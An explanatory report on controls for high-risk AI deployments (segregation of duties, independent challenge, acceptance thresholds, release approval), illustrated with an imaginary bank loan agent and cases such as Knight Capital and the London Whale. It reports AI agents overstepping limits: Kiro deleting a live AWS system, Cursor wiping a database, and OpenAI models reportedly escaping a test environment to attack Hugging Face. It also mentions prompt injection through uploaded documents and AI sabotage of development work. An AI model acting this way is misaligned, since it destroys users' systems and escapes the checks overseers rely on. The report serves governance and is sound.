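# Independent challenge, segregation of duties and formal release approval for high-risk AI deployments

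## What counts as a high-risk AI deployment, and which extra controls it calls for

A high-risk AI deployment is a use of an AI system in which an error or abuse could seriously harm people, finances or public safety. Deployment means using a system for real tasks, rather than building or testing it. The risk depends more on the use than on the software. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* classes a chatbot as low-risk if it answers simple questions during business hours, when a staff member can monitor it. The risks grow if the same chatbot answers harder questions day and night with nobody monitoring it.

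Some baseline controls make sense for every system, including an inventory entry, a named owner, basic testing, and monitoring after launch. The other controls depend on the inventory. According to *Govern*, part of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a good inventory lets staff quickly find out how many models are running and how many users they affect, while a partial one may be of little use. The Australian Government wants each entry to record who is accountable, the system's purpose and limits, and its test results.

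High-risk deployments call for extra controls, but some risk, called residual risk, remains even after all safeguards are in place. The approver is the named person or body that decides whether the organisation can accept the residual risk and, if so, authorises release.

### A bank's loan agent

An imaginary bank gives its consumer loan applications to an AI agent, a system that works through a task in several steps and acts on the results. The agent reads each application and its supporting documents, such as payslips and bank statements. It then applies the bank's lending rules, decides the case, and sends any refusal. It decides 200,000 cases a year.

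In this example, a serious error is refusing someone whom the bank's own rules would accept. A loan officer can check for this error by reopening the file and applying the rules by hand, whereas nobody can find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan that was never made. Without such a check, the bank is unlikely to notice the error, because a wrongful refusal doesn't show up as a loss in its accounts the way a bad loan does. The applicant gets a letter and perhaps goes to a more expensive lender.

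The number of cases the agent handles makes this worse. If it gets one case in 200 wrong in this way, it turns away 1,000 eligible people a year, about four every working day. A loan officer with the same error rate and 2,000 cases a year would turn away ten. The agent's errors are also likely to cluster, because if it misreads the payslips of one large employer, it misreads them for everyone who works there.

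### The three lines

Large organisations commonly divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the people who build and run a system, and they own its risks. At the bank, these are the lending department and its engineers. The second line oversees those risks. It includes risk managers, compliance staff and validation specialists, who carry out technical checks on whether a system is sound and performs as expected for its intended use. The third line is internal audit.

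The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, separates the work of the second line from that of the third, which people often confuse. Internal auditors, the third line, evaluate whether the bank's risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the work of the validators in the second line. For example, a validator would run the loan agent on a sample of old files and count the wrong refusals. An auditor would check whether the validator had done that and whether anyone had fixed the problems found.

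Developers of general-purpose AI models now have a similar scheme to follow. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that developers must assign under the European Union's code of practice: risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight. The first three correspond fairly well to the three lines, and oversight sits above them. Developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report focuses on assigning roles because that part of the code most needs clarifying.

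An organisation chart showing three lines of defence proves little by itself. The Federal Reserve's view is that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That is fair, but a reviewer who reports to the head of lending will find it harder to stay rigorous.

### Four tests for high risk

Extra controls apply only after someone has classified the use as high-risk. Bank regulators, EU lawmakers, the US government and the AI laboratories each have their own test, and the tests give different results for the loan agent.

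**Materiality.** US bank regulators consider a model's materiality, or how much it matters to the bank. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance bases materiality on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much weight the model's output carries in business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgement of how important the model's task is, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks rank high. If a bank deems a model immaterial on these grounds, it need only keep the model on its list, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models warrant closer and more rigorous oversight.

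The loan agent would score high on exposure at almost any lender. Yet the guidance does not cover it, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. A traditional statistical credit score doing the same job would be covered. For anything the guidance omits, the regulators say a bank's own risk practices should guide its controls. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the regulators also planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

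A deeper gap is that the Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under this definition, if a model wrongly refuses a thousand loan applicants, the bank counts the interest it would have earned. It counts the harm to the applicants only if that harm leads to a loss for the bank, such as through a lawsuit.

The EU's AI Act starts from the people affected. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and essential services. One entry covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, which plainly includes the loan agent. The bank could not take the agent off the list by having an employee confirm each decision, because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's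 purpose. The exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people. Splitting the agent into small modules that each look harmless would not help either, because the draft treats linked components that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

The requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July to postpone them. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing compliance, which had made the burden heavier than expected. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only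 one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month.

Because the list is exhaustive, classification depends on the exact scope of each entry. The draft guidelines exclude company loans from the credit entry, even where the system assesses an owner who backs the loan. They also exclude holiday loans and systems that only set the price of credit. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, also excludes systems that only monitor a bank's credit exposures after it has lent.

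Fraud detection tools are hard for the bank to classify. Under the draft, a tool whose main purpose is detecting financial fraud falls outside the credit entry, even if its output feeds the credit decision. Such a tool could wrongly flag a genuine payslip as forged and lead the bank to refuse an eligible applicant. If the bank builds the tool into the agent, the rule on combined systems might bring it under the credit entry, but the draft is unclear on this.

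US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, health, safety or access to credit. Agencies must also presume that 15 listed categories are high-impact, and the list is open-ended. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must give written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary.

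*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) recounts how the Biden and Trump administrations both issued memos that set minimum risk practices for agencies to have in place before they use AI. It traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

The memo doesn't cover private banks. If a federal lending programme ran the same agent, the presumption would apply, because the list includes decisions on applications for critical federal services such as loans. The weak point is the phrase "principal basis". If the agent only summarised each file and suggested an answer, the agency could argue that the official's judgement was the basis for the decision, even if a tired official agreed with the agent 98 times in 100. The Office of Management and Budget accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without meeting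 the definition. It also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. A one-month pilot on 5% of the loan agent's cases might count as limited, but it would still decide about 830 real applications.

**Capability thresholds.** Laboratories that develop the most capable models judge risk by what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a laboratory's policy calls for stronger safeguards. This test is useful for a general-purpose model whose worst use isn't in anyone's statement of purpose, a case the other three tests handle badly. It is nearly useless for the loan agent, because misreading a payslip takes no dangerous ability and a weaker model may well do it more often.

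An organisation that relied on only one of these tests would leave serious uses without extra controls. It is safer to treat a use as high-risk if it meets any of the tests, and then to ask, as the definition does, whether an error or abuse could seriously harm someone. Caution is worthwhile at this stage because once staff have classed a system as low-risk, no independent reviewer looks at it, so nobody is well placed to notice a mistake.

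### Five failures and the controls that answer them

Baseline controls leave gaps. The named owner of a system may also be the person who wants it released quickly, and the builders usually do the basic testing themselves. The table lists five such failures and the control meant to stop each.

| Failure | How it might happen at the bank | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One person can push a bad change through | An engineer alters how the agent reads income, approves the change and releases it alone | **Segregation of duties**: dividing a task so that no one person or system can build, check, approve and release the same thing |
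| Builders miss or excuse their own errors | The team puts a run of wrong refusals down to messy documents | **Independent challenge**: critical review by people who did not build the system, do not gain from its release, and can get it changed |
| The standard bends to fit the result | The agent wrongly refuses 2% of eligible applicants in testing, and the team then decides that 2% is acceptable | **Acceptance thresholds**: measurable pass marks, fixed before testing, that a system must meet before release |
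| Nobody tried to break it | An applicant hides instructions to the agent in an uploaded document; an honest applicant sends a blurred scan | **Abuse testing**, for deliberate misuse or manipulation, and **failure testing**, for inputs, components or honest users that go wrong without an attacker |
| Nobody owned the decision | A trial grows month by month until the agent is deciding every case | **Release approval**: a recorded decision that allows a specific version for a specific purpose under stated conditions |

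US bank regulators use the name "effective challenge" for independent challenge that has expertise, independence and standing.

The controls depend on one another. A pass mark means little if the engineer who has to meet it can also change it, and an approver who never sees the challengers' objections can't take them into account. The Office of Management and Budget combines independent review with formal approval for high-impact uses. A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in development examines the impact assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk, who then signs.

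### Why some uses justify the cost

Extra controls take time from people who are hard to hire. NIST notes that every organisation has finite resources for managing risk. It says organisations usually allocate them by estimating how bad a harm would be and how likely it is, multiplying the two into a score, and placing the score on a scale such as red, amber and green.

In an invented but plausible example, the five controls cost the bank $400,000 a year, or $2 a case, and halve the 1,000 wrong refusals, so each prevented refusal costs $800. An applicant who has to borrow $15,000 over five years at 14% instead of 8% pays about $2,700 more in interest, so the controls save people over three times what they cost. The halving is an assumption. If the controls prevented only 100 refusals, each would cost $4,000, which is more than the interest saved, and the controls would need another justification.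 For a tool that summarises 2,000 internal meetings a year, the same controls would cost $200 a summary and guard against mistakes that someone who was in the room can usually correct.

How often a system is used is only part of its risk. A hospital might use a dosing tool fifty times a year and still need every control, because one wrong dose can kill. Multiplying likelihood by severity also works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood, as is often the case when a laboratory releases a model with new abilities. The top of the scale that NIST describes covers irreparable losses, and a use that could cause one belongs in the high-risk class even when that loss seems unlikely.

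The bank pays the $400,000, but most of the saving goes to the applicants. A bank that counts only its own costs and savings might reasonably conclude that the controls are not worth buying, which is a large part of the argument for having outsiders require them.

Controls have drawbacks for the public too. The Australian Government advises organisations to assess the consequences of not deploying a system along with its risks. If the loan agent answers in minutes where staff took two weeks, applicants keep waiting two weeks while the agent is under review. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to keep risk practices proportionate to the expected risk and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Applying the full set of controls to every deployment could also weaken the review of dangerous uses, because the bank may have only a handful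 of people who can properly challenge an AI agent, and reviewing the meeting summariser would take them away from the loan agent.

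## Segregation of duties: separating those who build, test, approve and release

Segregation of duties comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who both receives the cash and keeps the ledger can pocket $100 and leave it out of the ledger, and the books will still balance. If one clerk holds the cash and another keeps the ledger, a thief needs an accomplice, and a mistake shows up when someone compares the cash with the ledger. The same division protects an AI system from a malicious insider, though in most organisations it will more often catch a mistake made in a hurry.

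### Which duties to keep apart

An AI system involves at least six duties: writing the code and prompts, choosing and holding the test data, running the tests, approving a version, releasing it, and monitoring it in use. Prompts belong with code because changing one sentence in the loan agent's instructions can alter who gets a loan.

Six duties make fifteen possible pairs. These ten do the most damage when one person holds both.

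| Duties in the same hands | What can go wrong with the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Writing and holding the test data | The engineer tunes the agent to the files that will test it, so its score rises but its lending gets no better |
| Writing and running the tests | The engineer reruns a failed test until it passes, or drops the blurred scans as unfair |
| Writing and approving | The engineer misread a lending rule while coding and misreads it again while reviewing |
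| Writing and releasing | A late-night fix reaches applicants before anyone else has read it |
| Writing and watching | The engineer puts complaints down to difficult applicants, or turns off a noisy alarm |
| Holding the test data and approving | A manager who wants the release picks files that the agent handles well |
| Running the tests and approving | Nobody asks what the tests left out |
| Approving and releasing | A manager approves version 12 and releases version 13, and nobody compares them |
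| Approving and watching | The manager has a reason to play down signs that the approval was a mistake |
| Releasing and watching | An operator releases an unapproved version and deletes the log entry |

A bank short of staff can combine some of the other five duties. The same validators can usually hold the test files and run the tests, as long as they choose the files before they see any results. Holding the files gives someone little extra power over releasing the agent or monitoring it, and the people who monitor the live agent are a good source of new test cases. Testers are less suited to releasing the agent, because under pressure they could release a version before the results are in. They may also be slow to report a live fault that their own tests missed.

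At the bank, the lending department's engineers write the code and prompts. One validation specialist in the second line chooses and holds the test files, and another runs the tests. The approver comes from outside the engineering team. An operations team that writes no lending code releases the approved version, and an analyst in the risk department monitors it, rechecking a sample of refusals by hand each week. Internal auditors check that nobody has ended up with two of these jobs, which tends to happen when people change teams and keep their old access.

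### Enforcing the separation with software

A written rule is easy to skip under deadline pressure, so it helps if the software blocks the forbidden step. At the bank, an engineer's account can edit a working copy of the agent but cannot open the test files or access the live system.

When a change is ready, the engineer asks to merge it into a protected branch, the copy of the code from which the bank builds every release. The code repository blocks the merge until someone other than the author approves it, and it cancels the approval if the author makes further edits. Otherwise, an author could get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. The block has to apply to administrators too, because an administrator who can switch it off can merge their own change without anyone else's approval.

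The build system packages the code, prompts and settings into one version and computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. Validators test that exact version. If the approver accepts the results, they sign the hash with a digital key that the builders do not hold. The live servers run only versions with a valid signature. If an engineer changes the version after testing, its hash no longer matches the signed one, so the servers reject it.

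Some jobs, such as deleting records or repairing the live system at night, don't fit this route. For these, the bank can use two-person authorisation. Nobody has standing permission. One person requests permission, another grants it, and it expires after an hour or so.

Hiding the test files is not enough if engineers can see their scores, because they can submit many versions of the agent and report the best result. Suppose they submit twenty versions, and each wrongly refuses 2% of eligible applicants, but on different files. In a test on 500 eligible applicants, each version should make about ten wrong refusals. By luck alone, the best of the twenty will typically make about five, and the team will report an error rate of 1%. Validators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and keeping a fresh set of files for the final test.

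### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a technician missed one server during a software release. The automated trading software contained no AI, but an AI system could fail in the same way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

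According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was updating the system that sent its orders to the exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check for this system, although other groups at the firm had written procedures.

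On 1 August the reused switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg used to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

A second technician who compared the eight servers would probably have spotted the mistake, but other safeguards were missing too. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to any control that could stop the orders. Having a second person check a release makes a bad release less likely but does little to contain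 one that gets through. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under its rule on market access.

### When an AI agent makes the change

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS normally requires it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises this account, which four people gave to the Financial Times.

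Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer inquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The newspaper reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

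The two accounts differ on whether Kiro or the engineer was at fault, but in both, one set of permissions was enough to delete a live system without anyone else having to agree. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live (production) systems.

Putting a person between the agent and the live system does not always stop errors from reaching it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including six hours when shoppers could not check out. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, it inferred inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer who might have caught the error followed the advice. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues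 caused by use of AI tools* reported that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing this requirement.

Agents can also act too fast for anyone to step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes how the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. At that speed, a second person can help only by approving the action before it starts. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI, and its count can't be converted to a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

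An organisation that lets agents build and release software should give each agent its own identity and permissions, as it would a member of staff. At the bank, the agent that writes code could edit working copies but not merge or release them. Another agent could release versions but not edit them, and the servers would still require the approver's signature. Separate identities also keep the logs accurate, because anything an agent does under an engineer's login is recorded as the engineer's action.

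An engineer can easily get around the separation between author and reviewer by asking an AI agent to make a change. The agent submits the change under its own name, and the engineer approves it as the reviewer. The repository records two parties, but the only person who has looked at the change is the engineer who asked for it. The bank should treat an agent and whoever instructs it as one party and require somebody else to approve the change. Separate logins also don't make two agents independent if both run on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes.

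AI developers also have to consider that an agent might sabotage their work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review to limit AI models' opportunities for sabotage. Once AI can automate AI research, the policy also recommends controls on human insiders, including the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plans include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems.

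### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%, and the bank has paid for a second check that finds no additional faults.

Most pairs of checkers make partly correlated errors. If each checker misses a share *p* of the faults, the pair misses *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of the faults, more than five times the 1% that two independent checkers would miss.

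Checkers may also be less careful when they know someone else is checking. If each misses 32% of faults instead of 10%, two checkers together miss about 10% even if their errors are independent, the same as one careful checker.

Hospitals have long experience with this problem because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. Only three of the studies were randomised trials, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019). The review also found that most of the comparative studies had not defined or measured how independent the nurses' checks were.

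A later study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses caring for more than 1,500 patients in a children's hospital, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from PCHSS, an Australian research centre. Many of the checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew something about the first nurse's answer. The abstract in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors* reports that primed double-checking brought no benefit over single-checking in the number or severity of errors. The study was observational, so nurses may have double-checked the medicines that were harder to get right.

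The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient safety organisation, agrees that good studies of independent double checks are scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues for keeping the checks and using them judiciously. Patient Safety Solutions cites studies in community pharmacies where the second check caught a mistake in between 2.6% and 4.2% of cases, and roughly half of those mistakes could have mattered. A second person does catch errors, but it remains unclear whether this makes patients safer than one careful check would.

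An engineer's note such as "small fix, all tests pass" can easily prime the loan agent's reviewers too. They would do better to decide a sample of loan files by hand before seeing the agent's decisions.

### Two people who both stand to gain

Organisations also use the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree to a decision, to stop deliberate wrongdoing. Economists have tested it with bribery games. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants play one at the University of Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which tripled before reaching the official. An official who took the money could grant the briber a favour worth 16 units, which cost the official 4 and the public 24. The players stayed together for ten rounds.

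With one official, 25% of the possible corrupt deals went through. In other groups, two officials had to agree, and the rate rose to 47% when each received the full bribe and to 42% when they split it. If they had decided independently, requiring both to agree should have pushed the rate below 25%. Officials who kept disagreeing could exchange messages for a minute, and Schikora analysed the messages and found that the profit motive crowded out concern for others. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption among groups than individuals in China and Germany (*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*).

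*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) describes an experiment by Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch that gave the four-eyes principle some support. Two bribers had to agree before they could pay, and they could not talk to each other. They paid fewer bribes than single bribers did, but only when the game was repeated.

Horten suspected that talking explained the conflicting results and ran a test with 177 people at the University of Passau. A bribe worked only if two officials both accepted it, and in some sessions they could first chat for 30 seconds. Individual officials accepted 50% of bribes without the chat and 52% with it, but the share that both accepted rose from 25% to 41%. In the formula above, chatting raised the correlation between the two officials' choices from roughly zero to nearly 0.6. The result is tentative because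 this was a student paper whose participants played for snacks.

In all these games, everyone who had to agree to the corrupt deal also gained from it. A bank can avoid that by not tying reviewers' bonuses to the release, and it can rotate reviewers so that the same pair doesn't work together for years. It could also have reviewers record their verdicts before discussing them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes a second check compulsory for one use of AI, identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Given the evidence from hospitals, the requirement to check separately may be the most important part of the rule. However, EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider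 it disproportionate. A wrong match there can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Dividing the work without losing the whole picture

Separating duties can leave each person with only part of the evidence. Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that risk, engineering and business teams often gather evidence about the same AI system independently, and that no one ends up with a complete view of it.

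A similar worry arose at OpenAI in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

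OpenAI disputes the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides accept that different senior staff are responsible for different risks, so the dispute is mainly about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

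Constantin is concerned that no single team now has an overall view, while OpenAI says the separate strands of work come together under Jain. Segregation of duties depends more on whom the assessors report to than on what their team is called. Assessors who report to a head of safety are still separate from the people who build and sell the models, unless the head of safety is also accountable for launch dates. Neither Constantin's account nor OpenAI's makes clear whether that is the case.

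### What small teams can do instead

A company with three engineers cannot fill six separate roles. If it can separate only one duty, it should stop people from releasing their own changes, so that a second person checks the work before it reaches anyone outside the company. Two engineers can take turns: when one writes a change, the other tests, approves and releases it. The company can also pay an outsider for a day or two to choose the test files and run the final test.

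A developer working alone cannot separate these duties and has to rely on weaker substitutes. The developer can wait a day and reread a change before releasing it, or try it on 1% of cases with an automatic stop if errors rise. The developer can also send the logs to someone else who will read them and keep a copy the developer cannot edit. The owner of a small shop with one bookkeeper uses a similar check by opening the bank statements personally.

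Most of these substitutes limit a mistake or reveal it afterwards. That may be enough for the loan agent, because the bank can reopen a wrongly refused application. For a hospital dosing tool, finding the mistake afterwards may be too late, so a team with nobody to make a second check should not release the tool.

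## Independent challenge inside the organisation

Separating duties means a second person sees the loan agent before release. That person may still review it carelessly, or find a fault and fail to get anyone to fix it. Independent challenge is meant to prevent both. Banks have long experience with it because US regulators have expected what they call "effective challenge" since 2011.

### What a challenger needs

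Under the Federal Reserve's current guidance, challengers need the expertise to criticise a model properly, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. A bank can still produce a complete, signed review when one of these is missing, so the gap is hard to see from the file.

Reviewers who lack expertise tend to check what they can, such as whether every document is present and signed. Reviewing the loan agent takes knowledge of both lending and engineering, which one person rarely has. A lending specialist knows that many warehouse workers are paid weekly, but may not know that the agent can reach a different decision when it reads the same file again. An engineer probably knows about the inconsistent decisions but not the weekly pay. The bank would do better to have a lending specialist and an engineer review the agent together.

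Reviewers who lack independence often find faults but call them minor. They may lack independence because they report to the head of lending or because their bonus is tied to loan volumes. A validator who suggests a fix and later reviews it also lacks full independence, which is easy to overlook, because they are partly assessing their own work.

A reviewer has standing if the builders must answer objections, the reviewer can escalate unresolved ones to more senior people, and the release waits in the meantime. Without standing, the builders can acknowledge a valid objection and still release on schedule without changing anything. A bank can test for standing by asking when a reviewer last delayed or changed a release. If nobody can remember a case, the reviewers lack standing, unless the engineers are unusually good.

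### The US guidance before and after April 2026

Under the original US guidance, SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's covering letter to banks, *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Validators were generally expected to have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation, but an independent party had to review that work critically and do more of its own. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

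The earlier model risk guidance for banks described in detail separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. In April 2026, regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which drops most of that detail, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The new guidance puts the rigour of a review above the reviewers' place in the organisation.

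They also changed the three conditions. Competence became expertise and influence became standing, which makes little difference. Incentives became independence, which is narrower because it removes a reviewer's reason to keep quiet without adding a reason to speak up, such as credit for finding serious faults. The Federal Reserve still warns of conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but it leaves banks to decide what to do about them. It has also dropped the annual review, and the timing now depends on the model.

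The new guidance also has less legal force than the old. Supervisors will not criticise firms merely for ignoring it, although a footnote lets them act on unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the old guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

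Supporters of the change argue that banks and examiners had turned principles into a checklist. Orrick reports that, according to industry feedback and recent comments from the OCC, the old guidance was applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. Banks had spent heavily on fixed validation cycles and documentation. A small bank that revalidates a stable model every year just to keep to a fixed schedule has less time for a model that is going wrong. American Banker, though critical overall, accepts that rigidly applying rules written for statistical models was slowing the careful deployment of large language models.

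The article objects that regulators removed a framework for generative and agentic AI without replacing it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it challenges its AI agents, and the bank now has to work out the answer alone. According to the article, regulators wrote SR 11-7 because banks had relied, before the 2008 financial crisis, on models that underestimated how far losses would coincide in a crash and that nobody independent had challenged enough. Companies such as Enron and WorldCom had risk committees or internal auditors, but the article argues that these were not designed to challenge decisions.

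That last point also supports the regulators, since a separate validation department can be as much a formality as a risk committee. But rigour is hard for outsiders to measure. An examiner can establish who reports to whom in an afternoon, but has to redo part of a review to judge whether it was rigorous.

### The London Whale

The London Whale case at JPMorgan Chase, named after a trader's nickname, shows what can happen to a separate review team under pressure. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The office had exceeded its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A new model built inside the office cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million, bringing the office back under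 its limit. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was outside the office, approved the model. The bank's own task force, which reported on the losses in January 2013, found that people in the office had pressed the reviewers to hurry, and that this may have made the reviewers readier to overlook flaws. The model ran on spreadsheets filled in by copying and pasting. The reviewers did little back-testing (comparing a model's estimates with what later happened). They also didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and so presumably more accurate.

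After the losses, the bank found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. The sum is twice the average, so the formula produced half the intended result and probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

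Either side of the argument over SR 26-2 could cite this case. The reviewers were organisationally separate, and SR 11-7 had been issued nine months earlier, yet the review was poor. A rigorous reviewer would have asked why the estimate had halved while the positions had not. But the reviewers skipped that question while under pressure from the people who wanted the model, and separate reporting lines and explicit authority exist to help reviewers resist such pressure. A bank probably needs both structure and rigour. Regulators can check structure far more easily than rigour, so they have a reason to keep asking for it.

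### Britain and Singapore

British regulators still expect independent challenge. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in a statement called SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. One principle is that independent validation should provide continuing, effective challenge to how a bank develops and uses its models. Validators should work independently of the models' developers and owners, with enough standing to challenge them and enough access to the board to raise concerns. A senior manager is personally accountable for the whole framework. The British definition of a model includes systems whose output isn't a number and doesn't exclude generative AI, so a bank would struggle to argue that the loan agent falls outside it.

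Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued AI guidelines with a wider scope on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They therefore clearly cover the loan agent, which the US guidance clearly excludes. The authority also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*).

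The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has favoured independent review since at least 2024, when it published *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, a study of industry practice. The good practices it describes include independent validation or peer review before deployment, depending on the risk, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*. The draft guidelines of November 2025 would have required independent validation for higher-risk uses such as credit decisions, as summarised in BABL AI's *MAS Unveils Draft AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*. Independent review is not among the four headline expectations listed in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), which cover clear accountability, managing risk across the AI life cycle, third-party AI, and proportionality.

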